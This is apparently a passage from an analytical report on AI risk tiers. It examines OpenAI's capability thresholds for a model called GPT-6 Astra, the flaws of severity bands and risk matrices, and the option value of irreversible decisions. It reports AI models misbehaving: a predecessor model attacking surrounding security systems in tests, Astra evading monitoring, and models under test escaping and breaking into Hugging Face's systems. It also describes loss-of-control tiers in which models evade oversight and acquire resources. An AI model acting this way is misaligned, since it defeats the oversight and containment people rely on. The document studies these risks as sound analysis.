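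OpenAI considers severity in the first step, when it checks whether the harm could exceed its threshold for severe harm. The later steps assess whether the model has the relevant capability and whether safeguards make the harm unlikely enough.

By the third step, the process has moved far from the original harm, as the tests show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High biological tier. Astra refuses some of the questions, so OpenAI also calculates an upper limit on its score by counting refusals as correct answers.

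| What the test covers | Where the threshold comes from | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | The 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | The most common expert answers | 80% | 63% | 90% |
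| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | The 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds on the adjusted scores, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. Every threshold compares the model with human experts, which is a sensible way to judge whether it could replace an expert's advice, but a score of 63% does not show how many people an attack might kill.

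The tests for the Critical tier are even more indirect. In one, the model must predict how small changes affect a well-studied human protein, which OpenAI says is not itself a biological threat. OpenAI set a preliminary threshold of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, though it admits that such thresholds are difficult to set. Astra scored 0.40 on this test and passed none of the four Critical tests.

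Under its other policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also considers the scale of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so severity can still matter after the first step. However, the tier tables contain no estimates of severity. A higher estimate could lead OpenAI to require better safeguards, but it would not move a model to a higher tier.

### What High and Critical mean

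OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical capabilities could create a new kind of route to such harm, one "with no ready precedent". The definitions differ in the novelty of the route. Both use the same minimum threshold for severe harm, and neither specifies whether the harm has an upper limit.

| Category | High: capability and harm | Critical: capability and harm |
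|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps novices create known threats, so terrorist attacks become likelier and more frequent | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without people; could cause millions of deaths |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, so existing kinds of attack increase | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets; could lead to "catastrophe from unilateral actors" |
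| AI self-improvement | Matches giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant; an early sign of acceleration | Fully automates AI research; new risks could appear faster than OpenAI can identify and control them |

#### Biology

In the biological category, the harm at OpenAI's High level is more frequent attacks of a known kind, while OpenAI says a new agent at the Critical level could kill millions and leave society with few defences. Novelty can increase the loss because there may be no vaccine or treatment for a new pathogen.

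The line between OpenAI's High and Critical tiers does not separate bounded from unbounded harms. Some known pathogens are contagious, so a model rated only High could help a novice start an epidemic. The Critical tier uses "Class A" agents as its benchmark, referring to a priority list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). OpenAI describes these agents as deadly and easily transmitted. The list includes smallpox, which spreads from person to person, but also anthrax, which normally does not. A new agent like anthrax could kill everyone who inhaled it without starting an epidemic.

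The framework's 2023 beta version gave more weight to how many people could use a capability. It rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone at all to create a known biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat (OpenAI, 2023). The 2025 version dropped that condition, so a model that put a known contagious pathogen within everyone's reach might now be rated High. It would be Critical only if it could also create the pathogen without human intervention or help create a new threat.

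OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category but tests mainly for biology, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category. This focuses testing on the threats with the worst outcomes, but the shared rating doesn't distinguish between a nerve agent and a contagious virus. The rating could also be wrong about chemistry, since a model might be good at making toxic chemicals and poor at troubleshooting virology experiments.

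#### Cybersecurity

OpenAI defines its High and Critical cybersecurity tiers without specifying a number of deaths or dollars. At High, attackers can do more of what they already do, while at Critical they can do things that defenders have not seen, against targets that were previously too hard. OpenAI considers new methods the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. The worst possible loss is probably higher at Critical, since the harder targets include military and industrial systems. But a capability can meet the Critical definition even if each attack it enables is small, and a High model could cause enormous losses by repeating ordinary attacks.

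A self-spreading attack does not need a new software flaw. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread around the world through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, because many people had not installed the update. A High model might help someone build a similar worm, while an attacker might use a Critical model only to break into a single bank.

The three catastrophic scenarios that OpenAI used to design Astra's safeguards show how much the Critical tier covers:

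- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, such as industrial control systems
- a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars

The first harm is unbounded if nothing stops the exploit before it reaches every vulnerable machine. The damage from the second depends heavily on how long engineers take to restore the service and whether anyone dies in the meantime. The third could be limited to the money the attackers can reach, and banks might reverse some of the transfers. Planning for a loss of several billion dollars is still wise, but that loss would fall far below the framework's own floor of hundreds of billions, so "Critical" does not guarantee a loss of any particular size.

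The description of the harm also seems to belong to an older definition. In 2023, OpenAI required a Critical model to be able to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for many well-defended critical systems, which is easier to meet, but its description of the harm is almost unchanged and still refers to exploits for "all software".

#### AI self-improvement

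OpenAI's self-improvement tiers mostly measure speed. OpenAI treats High as a milestone for preparing safeguards and doesn't tie it to a separate disaster. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it causes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time OpenAI needed in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

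At that speed, OpenAI would produce five generations of models in the time one used to take, and its staff would have four weeks to understand each model before the next arrived. The speed test gives poor warning because OpenAI would have to wait several months to confirm the result, and three new generations would already exist after 12 weeks. OpenAI itself calls speed a lagging indicator and the superhuman agent a leading one. The leading indicator matters far more for a risk that OpenAI considers potentially irremediable.

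### Tiers in OpenAI's framework for regulators

The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The two higher tiers for cyberattacks and weapons largely repeat High and Critical, even though OpenAI sets a much lower floor for harm in this document. Tier 1 covers models that add little to public information or give modest help to people who already have some skill.

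What rises from tier to tier therefore differs by category:

- **Cyberattacks.** Automation rises first, then the novelty of the attacks and the strength of the targets.
- **Weapons.** The model first helps experts slightly, then helps novices with known threats, and finally helps experts create new ones or does the work itself.
- **Loss of control.** The model becomes more competent, more independent and harder to monitor. At Tier 3 it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading human control.

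The loss-of-control tiers come closest to measuring whether people could recover. If nobody can reliably monitor a model, people may discover its damage too late to repair it. One Tier 3 example is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it, so its harm could keep growing. These descriptions suggest unbounded harm more strongly than anything in the cybersecurity tiers. But OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

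The weapons table's title includes nuclear and radiological threats, but Tier 2 refers only to biological and chemical ones, so a model that helped someone build a known type of nuclear weapon would not clearly fit any tier. Harmful manipulation has no tiers, although it is one of the four specified risks for which the EU's Code of Practice asks for measurable tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing a model beforehand.

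### How other developers' tiers rise

Other developers attach different meanings to a higher level. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one "critical capability level" for weapons and one for cyberattacks. A model reaches either level if its help would add to the expected harm on a severe scale, but neither domain has a higher level for greater harm. AI research has two levels, the lower for speeding up progress and the higher for automating the work of whole research teams.

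Microsoft's February 2025 framework has four levels, from low to critical. The more a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, the higher its level.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework in July 2025 with yellow and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk they consider intolerable. A model at the red line is closer to causing the intolerable outcome than one at the yellow line, so a model can cross from yellow to red without the potential outcome becoming more severe. This makes the purpose of the lower level clearer than OpenAI's labels do, because readers are unlikely to mistake an early warning for a less severe outcome.

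### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI's framework is unusually strict about Critical models. In all three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Astra tested this requirement in the summer of 2026.

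| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses work on the model that does not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) is on hold, while smaller-scale training continues |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
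| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came a day after the company reached its conclusion, and the release followed 27 days later. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The two events overlapped, so it is hard to say how much of the delay resulted from the Critical finding.

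#### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI stopped the parts of Astra's development that did not meet its new controls and let others continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

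Whether this followed the instruction depends on what counts as "specifying" a Critical standard. On a lenient reading, the controls announced on 7 August were the standard, so any work that met them could go ahead. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped until OpenAI had worked out every safeguard a Critical model needs, including those against misuse after release. OpenAI was still defining some of its security requirements during August. The strict reading fits the word "halt" better, but following it could have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to design the safeguards.

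The framework describes safeguards that would meet the High standard, but it has no equivalent for Critical, and OpenAI did not update it before Astra reached that level. OpenAI has since published a good deal about the measures it took, but outsiders have no written standard to compare them with and must rely on the company's judgement that they are enough. A standard published before the first Critical model would have made that judgement much easier to check.

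#### Was Astra really Critical?

The evidence for the designation is strong but not uniform. OpenAI reports that Astra, without human guidance, found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High because it could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not complete attacks on such targets without help.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes outside tests in which Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings could be right, because the testers used different targets and set-ups, but they show that "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement. OpenAI chose the more cautious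 rating, which took more time and required more safeguards.

#### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI based Astra's release on evidence that severe harm had become unlikely enough. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers at first and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions.

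OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed.

All of these results concern the chance that something goes wrong. The published case for release includes no estimate of how many people or systems a successful attack could harm, or how long recovery would take. If the safeguards cut the chance of each catastrophic scenario to one in 10,000, that might be acceptable for a bank intrusion but too high for a worm that could disable hospitals worldwide. OpenAI puts both under one tier, which makes it easy to ask for the same level of safety in each case.

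### What the top tier shows about later models

OpenAI has no tier above Critical. On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it called its most capable models for cybersecurity tasks so far. Both received the same Critical rating as GPT-6 Astra, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes. In September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Sol, its cheaper alternative to Astra, only High, so the cheaper line reached Critical within 11 weeks of the first Critical release.

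The rating was informative when it separated Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the share of Irregular's test tasks solved rose from 15% to 38% between the two models. A later model that solved 90% would get the same rating as the one that solved 38%. A reader who saw only the ratings would conclude that nothing had changed. The instruction to halt development would also have little effect, because OpenAI had already specified safeguards for that tier.

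OpenAI can still respond to a stronger model in other ways. It tests every new frontier model and can decide that existing safeguards are no longer sufficient. It adjusted the GPT-6.2 models to refuse more high-risk requests after finding that they were less resistant to some attacks on their safeguards. When it announced Astra's rating, it also said that later models "will demand more of us". But these responses depend on OpenAI noticing that it needs to do more, whereas a tier is meant to set that point in advance.

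GPT-6.2 Astra did cross a different threshold, becoming the first model OpenAI released that was High for self-improvement. Separate categories therefore keep the system useful for longer than one overall rating would, but each category becomes less useful as models reach its top tier.

One solution is to keep adding tiers. OpenAI has suggested that all developers face a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate, according to ai-today.org's AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal leaves the exact thresholds open. New tiers based only on capability would identify stronger models but would not show whether the possible harm had changed in kind. OpenAI could add that information now by stating which of its three cyber scenarios each Critical model makes easier, and by how much. This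 would distinguish a model that makes self-spreading attacks much easier from one that mainly helps criminals break into banks.

### Why use capability tiers at all?

The best argument for capability tiers is that a developer can check them before anyone is hurt. For example, a developer can observe directly whether a model finds unknown flaws in a browser. The AI Incident Tracker can score a cyberattack only after it happens, and a legal threshold of 50 deaths can prevent harm only if someone forecasts those deaths. OpenAI was able to restrict work on Astra in August because its tier did not require an attack to happen first.

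Tiers also avoid some disagreements that are hard to settle, such as how many people an engineered virus would kill. Experts can agree on whether a model beats most virologists at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's tiers use fixed points of comparison, such as the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous model stays in its tier when newer models overtake it. The EU's standard of "high-impact capabilities" is relative, so it does not ensure this.

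These advantages depend on how well the tests indicate the ability and how well the ability indicates the harm. OpenAI treats its results as a lower limit, because better prompts or tools might reveal more ability. Two of its four High biology tests may have become too easy to show differences between models. It retired one of the older Critical tests partly because a label left in the test environment had let some versions of the model work out how many correct answers each question had. Problems like these can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

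The second link, between a capability and the harm it could cause, weakens as the world changes. Astra would become less dangerous if software companies used it to repair most of the serious flaws in their products, and more dangerous if hospitals cut their spending on backups, but its tier would stay the same in both cases. A periodic review of the harm attached to each tier would catch such changes. OpenAI says it reviews its categories from time to time, but its description of Critical cyber harm has barely changed, which suggests that it has paid more attention to the capabilities.

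A tier also describes a model's ability before safeguards, so it is a poor guide to the risk from the product people use. With normal access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable. With the special access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Its tier was Critical in both cases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant of the model, tested with OpenAI's external filters turned off, rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a variant that refused all of them, which greatly improved one layer of protection but did not change the model's tier.

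The safeguards required for a tier can also change. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it concludes that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. This makes some sense for a bounded harm such as fraud, where a second source of help may add little. Lowering safeguards is riskier for an engineered pandemic, because only one attempt has to succeed and each additional model gives more people a chance to try.

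## What is lost when harms are sorted into severity bands

OpenAI's tiers cannot show that one Critical model is more dangerous than another, because there is no tier above Critical. Severity bands that grade losses in deaths or dollars have the same problem, since two losses in the top band get the same grade even if one is much larger.

### The open top band

A severity scale is a function that gives each loss a label. Suppose the scale has n edges, t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ. A loss x then gets the label

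L(x) = k if tₖ < x ≤ tₖ₊₁, and L(x) = n if x > tₙ

Each severity band covers a range of losses, so a reader can't tell the exact size of a loss from its band. Two losses in a band from $1 million to $100 million can differ by a factor of 100 at most. The top band has no upper limit, so two losses in it can differ by any factor. A legal threshold such as California's $1 billion is the simplest case, because it puts every loss above it in a single band.

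The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* requires each axis of a risk chart to cover the full range of outcomes people consider possible. A top band with no upper limit meets that requirement, but only by giving all very large losses the same label.

Consider three harms, each of which costs more than $1 billion whenever it happens:

- **The capped harm** is a theft from accounts that hold $2 billion. The loss is equally likely to be any amount between $1 billion and $2 billion.
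- **The thinner-tailed harm** has no cap, but very large losses are rare.
- **The fatter-tailed harm** has no cap either, and very large losses are much more common.

The two uncapped harms follow a Pareto distribution, a standard formula for losses that can grow very large. If a loss exceeds the floor T, the chance that it also exceeds a larger amount x is (T/x)^a. A smaller tail index a means a fatter tail. The index is 3 for the harm with the thinner tail and 1.1 for the harm with the fatter one.

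The average loss above the floor is T plus the area under this curve from T upwards:

average = T + ∫ (T/x)^a dx = T + T/(a − 1) = aT/(a − 1)

With T at $1 billion, the average loss is $1.5 billion when a is 3 and $11 billion when a is 1.1. The formula works only when a is above 1, because at 1 or below the area is infinite and the loss has no finite average.

| | Capped harm | Thinner-tailed harm | Fatter-tailed harm |
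|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $11 billion |
| Median loss | $1.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Chance of exceeding $10 billion | None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| Chance of exceeding $100 billion | None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 158 |
| Label | Above the floor | Above the floor | Above the floor |

All three harms get the same label. Replacing the label with the average loss would single out the fatter-tailed harm, but the capped theft and the thinner-tailed harm would still look identical. The median would help even less, because half of the fatter-tailed events cost less than $1.9 billion, which is below the theft's maximum loss.

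Real losses have an upper limit. If that limit were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the average for the fatter-tailed distribution would fall from $11 billion to $7.8 billion. With an index of 0.5, the average would be about $630 billion under that limit and about $2 trillion under a limit ten times higher. In practice, when a distribution has no finite average, the estimate depends mainly on the largest loss the assessor thinks is possible.

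Adding bands helps only partly. Suppose the scale had more boundaries, at $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. An assessor who labelled each harm by its typical loss would put all three in the lowest of these bands. One who used the worst case would separate the theft from the two uncapped harms, but would put both of those in the top band, although their average losses differ by a factor of seven. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that a single band cannot record uncertainty that extends over several bands.

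### Cox's results on risk matrices

Many organisations combine severity bands with likelihood bands in a risk matrix, a grid in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. The EU's Code of Practice allows developers to report their estimates this way. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox compared such ratings with the product of frequency and severity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%), and that it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

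A grid with four cells is enough to show the reversal. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. A hazard is high risk if both values are above the line, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the case Cox used, in which more severe hazards are less frequent and the two values always add up to the same total, here 0.75.

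| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Rare and severe | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |
| Moderate, slightly more frequent | 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| Moderate, slightly more severe | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |

Both medium hazards are smaller than both low ones. The same is true of all hazards whose values add up to 0.75, since the medium ones have products below 0.125 and the low ones have products above it. Using the ratings to decide whether a medium hazard is larger than a low one would always give the wrong answer here, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for hazards like these. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the pattern to be common, because people have already worked hard to make the most serious hazards rare.

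Scores have the same weakness as colours. In an example from Krisper, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. Multiplying impact by frequency gives the car a higher score (2 × 3 = 6) than the plane (4 × 1 = 4), although the plane leaks more oil, at 200 litres a year. Krisper puts the car's annual total at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the reversal is worse than he reports.

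The cause is geometric. On a chart of likelihood against severity, hazards with the same product lie on a curve, while the cells of a matrix have straight edges. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions Cox set for a sensible matrix:

1. Every risk in the highest category is larger than every risk in the lowest.
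2. A small increase in likelihood and severity cannot move a risk straight from the lowest category to the highest.
3. Cells that contain equally large risks share a rating, at least in the highest and lowest categories.

Cox proved that a matrix can meet all three conditions only if every cell in the lowest likelihood row, and every cell in the lowest severity column, has the lowest rating. A three-by-three matrix with three colours then has only one possible colour scheme. Few organisations seem to follow it. A review in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, found that in most of the published matrices it examined, some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

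Cox's result assumes that severity has a maximum, but an open top band has none. An assessor would put most engineered pandemics in the cell for events with a likelihood below 1% and a loss above $1 billion. That cell includes both a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion (an expected loss of $1,000) and a 1-in-200 chance of losing $10 trillion (an expected loss of $50 billion). The highest rating would be wrong for the first risk and the lowest would be wrong for the second, so Cox's first condition requires the cell to have a middle rating.

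### What risk practitioners replied

Practitioners have mostly accepted the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that matrices prompt useful discussion, keep workshops on track and present complicated data concisely. In a later version of his reply, he agrees with Cox's conclusions but says they apply to poorly designed matrices, and that hardly anyone uses a grid with four cells. He also recommends merging entries when a list has more than 20 or 30 risks. This makes the list easier to rank but can hide an unbounded harm among bounded ones, for example if an assessor combines self-spreading malware with online fraud under "cyberattacks".

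*The risk matrix approach*, a paper by medical guideline developers, uses a five-by-five matrix to improve resolution. E. S. Levine proposed logarithmic scales, on which each band is, for example, ten times as large as the one below. Both changes reduce the number of very different risks that share a cell, but the top band still has no upper limit.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on twelve infection hazards from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, as in Cox's example. The largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest, so the matrix discarded a lot of information. But the real data contained no reversals, and the researchers found one only after adding four hypothetical hazards. They therefore advise people to keep using matrices, but sceptically and only to inform decisions. The test is reassuring about everyday hazards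 but gives little evidence about disasters, because none of the twelve hazards fell into the high or very high category.

The practitioners' defence is strongest when a matrix is used for screening and somebody then examines the important risks in detail. It is much weaker when the rating itself triggers a legal duty or decides whether a company can release a product, because the risk may not be examined any further. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against using such rankings for security threats at all, partly because they can hide that one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

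### Why multiplying probability by severity hides irreversibility

Cox treated the product of frequency and severity as the correct answer and measured how far matrices depart from it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the product itself misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion has the same product as a certain loss of $10 million.

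A severity band also doesn't show whether anyone can change course later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, showed that if people will know more later, an action they can't undo has an extra disadvantage, because it prevents them from using what they learn.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the argument with a forest that a government could preserve or convert to farmland. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. Farming yields 50 in each of two periods. The preserved forest yields 20 in the first period. In the second, it yields 120 if scientists have found valuable genetic material in it and nothing if they haven't. Each outcome has a 50% chance, and the government will know which it is before the second period starts.

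| Choice in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert, with no way back | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Preserve, and commit now to preserving in the second period | 20 | 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 0 = 60 | 80 |
| Preserve, and decide again after learning | 20 | 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 50 = 85 | 105 |
| Convert, if the forest could be restored free of charge | 50 | 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 50 = 85 | 135 |

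A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the first two rows and favors conversion, 100 to 80. But a government that preserves the forest in the first period can wait for the scientists' results and convert the land only if the forest turns out to be worthless. That plan is worth 105, so preserving is the better choice.

If the government could restore the forest for free, it should convert the land immediately, for a total of 135. The chance of losing something valuable is still 50%, and the loss in the second period would still be 120 if nobody restored the forest. A risk matrix that records only this chance and the size of the loss would give the same rating with or without free restoration, although the government should convert the land immediately only if restoration is free.

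An assessor could reply that a forest people can restore is a smaller loss, and lower its severity score. This helps, but it doesn't fix the conventional comparison for the forest that nobody can restore. That comparison already counts the full loss and still recommends conversion, because it averages the forest's future value before anyone knows what it is. The missing amount is

E[max(farm, forest)] − max(E[farm], E[forest]) = 85 − 60 = 25

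where E means the expected value and "farm" and "forest" are the yields in the second period. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes this as the value of information to someone who has kept the option open. It can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the net value of preserving when learning is possible, which is only 5 in this example (105 − 100).

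The OECD lists three conditions for the argument: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn by waiting. The new information must also be able to change the decision. If the forest would yield either 60 or 70, both more than farming, the scientists' results would not affect the decision and the option would be worth nothing. Publishing a model's weights is similar to converting the forest. Delaying it is valuable only if somebody uses the time to find out how dangerous the model is.

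People seem to follow this reasoning in practice. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will choose a less irreversible position today. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prediction holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, but acting late may allow irreversible warming.

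### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

A severity scheme can keep permanent losses visible by giving them their own place. Bostrom's 2002 grid sorted risks by scope and intensity, with probability as an optional third dimension. It did not show how many generations a harm would affect. His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the grid to include this.

The newer grid has five levels of scope: personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting humanity for many generations) and pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). It has three levels of severity: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. "Crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing.

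The grid records how long a harm lasts separately from how badly it affects each person. The loss of one obscure beetle species is permanent but barely noticeable, so it belongs in a different cell from human extinction. The grid also separates human extinction from a pandemic that humanity survives, which the scale that Saeri and colleagues used does not.

But the grid gives only a partial ranking. One harm is clearly worse than another if it is at least as high on both axes and higher on one. The grid cannot rank two harms when one has wider scope and the other is more severe, such as a long worldwide recession and a massacre in one region. Of the 105 possible pairs of different cells, 30 cannot be ranked for this reason.

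The grid also can't rank two harms in the same cell. Human extinction and a permanent global tyranny may both be existential catastrophes, but the grid doesn't show which is worse or more likely. Those differences could matter a great deal. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that, because the stakes are so high, even a tiny reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe could plausibly have a very high expected value.

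The grid also does not show whether a harm is bounded, since an outbreak that dies out by itself can fall in the same cell as one that only a vaccine can stop.

### Three ways to recover the lost information

An organisation can keep its bands and add a field for reversibility or for what limits the loss, or it can replace the bands with a distribution of losses. The last two columns show whether each remedy would distinguish the three billion-dollar harms described earlier.

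| Remedy | What the assessor has to supply | Capped from uncapped? | Thinner from fatter tail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility field | Who has to recover, what they would get back, how quickly and at what cost | No | No |
| Cap field | What would stop the loss, and at what size | Yes | No |
| Loss distribution | A probability for every size of loss | Yes | Yes |

HUDERIA already has a reversibility field. Filling it in requires judgement more than data, because the assessor has to imagine the recovery and decide whose recovery counts. The field does not distinguish between the three example harms, since they differ in size but not in whether the victims can recover.

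The reversibility rating also has to stay separate from the others. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices*, a 2026 study, notes that most matrices treat impact as one total measure, and compares them with matrices that have a third dimension. A third dimension adds little if the assessor then multiplies everything into one score, because a severe but easily reversible harm (5 × 1) could score the same as a slight but permanent one (1 × 5). Krisper criticises failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method, for a similar reason. The method multiplies severity by other factors, including how easily people can detect a fault, so better detection lowers the score even though the hazard is no smaller.

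To fill in a **cap field**, the assessor has to explain how the harm works and identify what would stop it. For the theft, the entry would be "$2 billion, the money in the accounts", and for the other two harms it would be "none". This takes technical knowledge but no statistics, and a confident wrong answer could be worse than a blank. For example, an assessor might enter one bank's balances as the cap and overlook that every bank has the same software flaw.

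The field records whether a harm is capped, but not its size or likelihood. It would flag the thinner-tailed harm as uncapped, although that harm has the same average loss as the theft and exceeds $10 billion only once in a thousand events. A regulator who put every uncapped harm first would sometimes neglect a larger capped one, such as the failure of a major dam.

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. From this list, an assessor can draw a loss distribution, a curve that shows the chance of exceeding each size of loss. The curve drops to zero at the maximum possible damage, so the assessor doesn't need a separate field to record that cap. They suggest an "other" category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, which makes the assessor put a probability on being wrong. Krisper recommends a similar approach, using computer simulations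 to combine ranges of estimates.

This remedy keeps the most information but is the hardest to carry out. Kaplan and Garrick say that one curve isn't enough, because the assessor is also uncertain about the curve itself and needs a family of curves to show that uncertainty. For most AI harms, there is too little data to narrow the family much. Someone assessing AI-enabled pandemics might draw one curve with a tail index of 3 and another with an index of 1.1, and have no good way to choose between them.

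The curve also leaves out recovery, because a $5 billion loss appears at the same point whether or not the victims get their money back. Kaplan and Garrick allow for several types of damage at once, such as lives and property, so an assessor could plot temporary and permanent losses separately. That would require a probability for every combination of the two. Long before experts can justify those probabilities for a harm that has never happened, they can usually say what would stop it and what nobody could restore. The two extra fields are therefore the more realistic place to start.

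## The same eight harms under each scheme

Grading the same eight harms under every scheme shows which differences the labels record. Two of the harms in the table are real. In 2024, criminals used deepfakes to impersonate an Arup employee's colleagues on a video call, and the engineering firm lost about $25 million. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The other six are invented, with enough detail to grade them.

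| Harm | What happens | Cap on the loss | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | An employee sends criminals $25 million | The money the employee can send | Yes, if someone repays it |
| Chemical attack | A model helps novices make a known nerve agent, which kills 200 people in one station | The people the agent reaches | Not for the dead |
| Engineered pathogen | A model helps an expert design a new contagious virus, which kills ten million people | None short of everyone susceptible | Not for the dead |
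| Power failure | A faulty AI control system blacks out a region for a week, costing $3 billion but no lives | The region's grid | Mostly |
| Self-spreading malware | Criminals direct a model to write a worm, which does $20 billion of damage but kills nobody | None short of every vulnerable machine | Mostly, from backups |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI models escape a test and enter another company's systems | The computers OpenAI runs the models on | Mostly |
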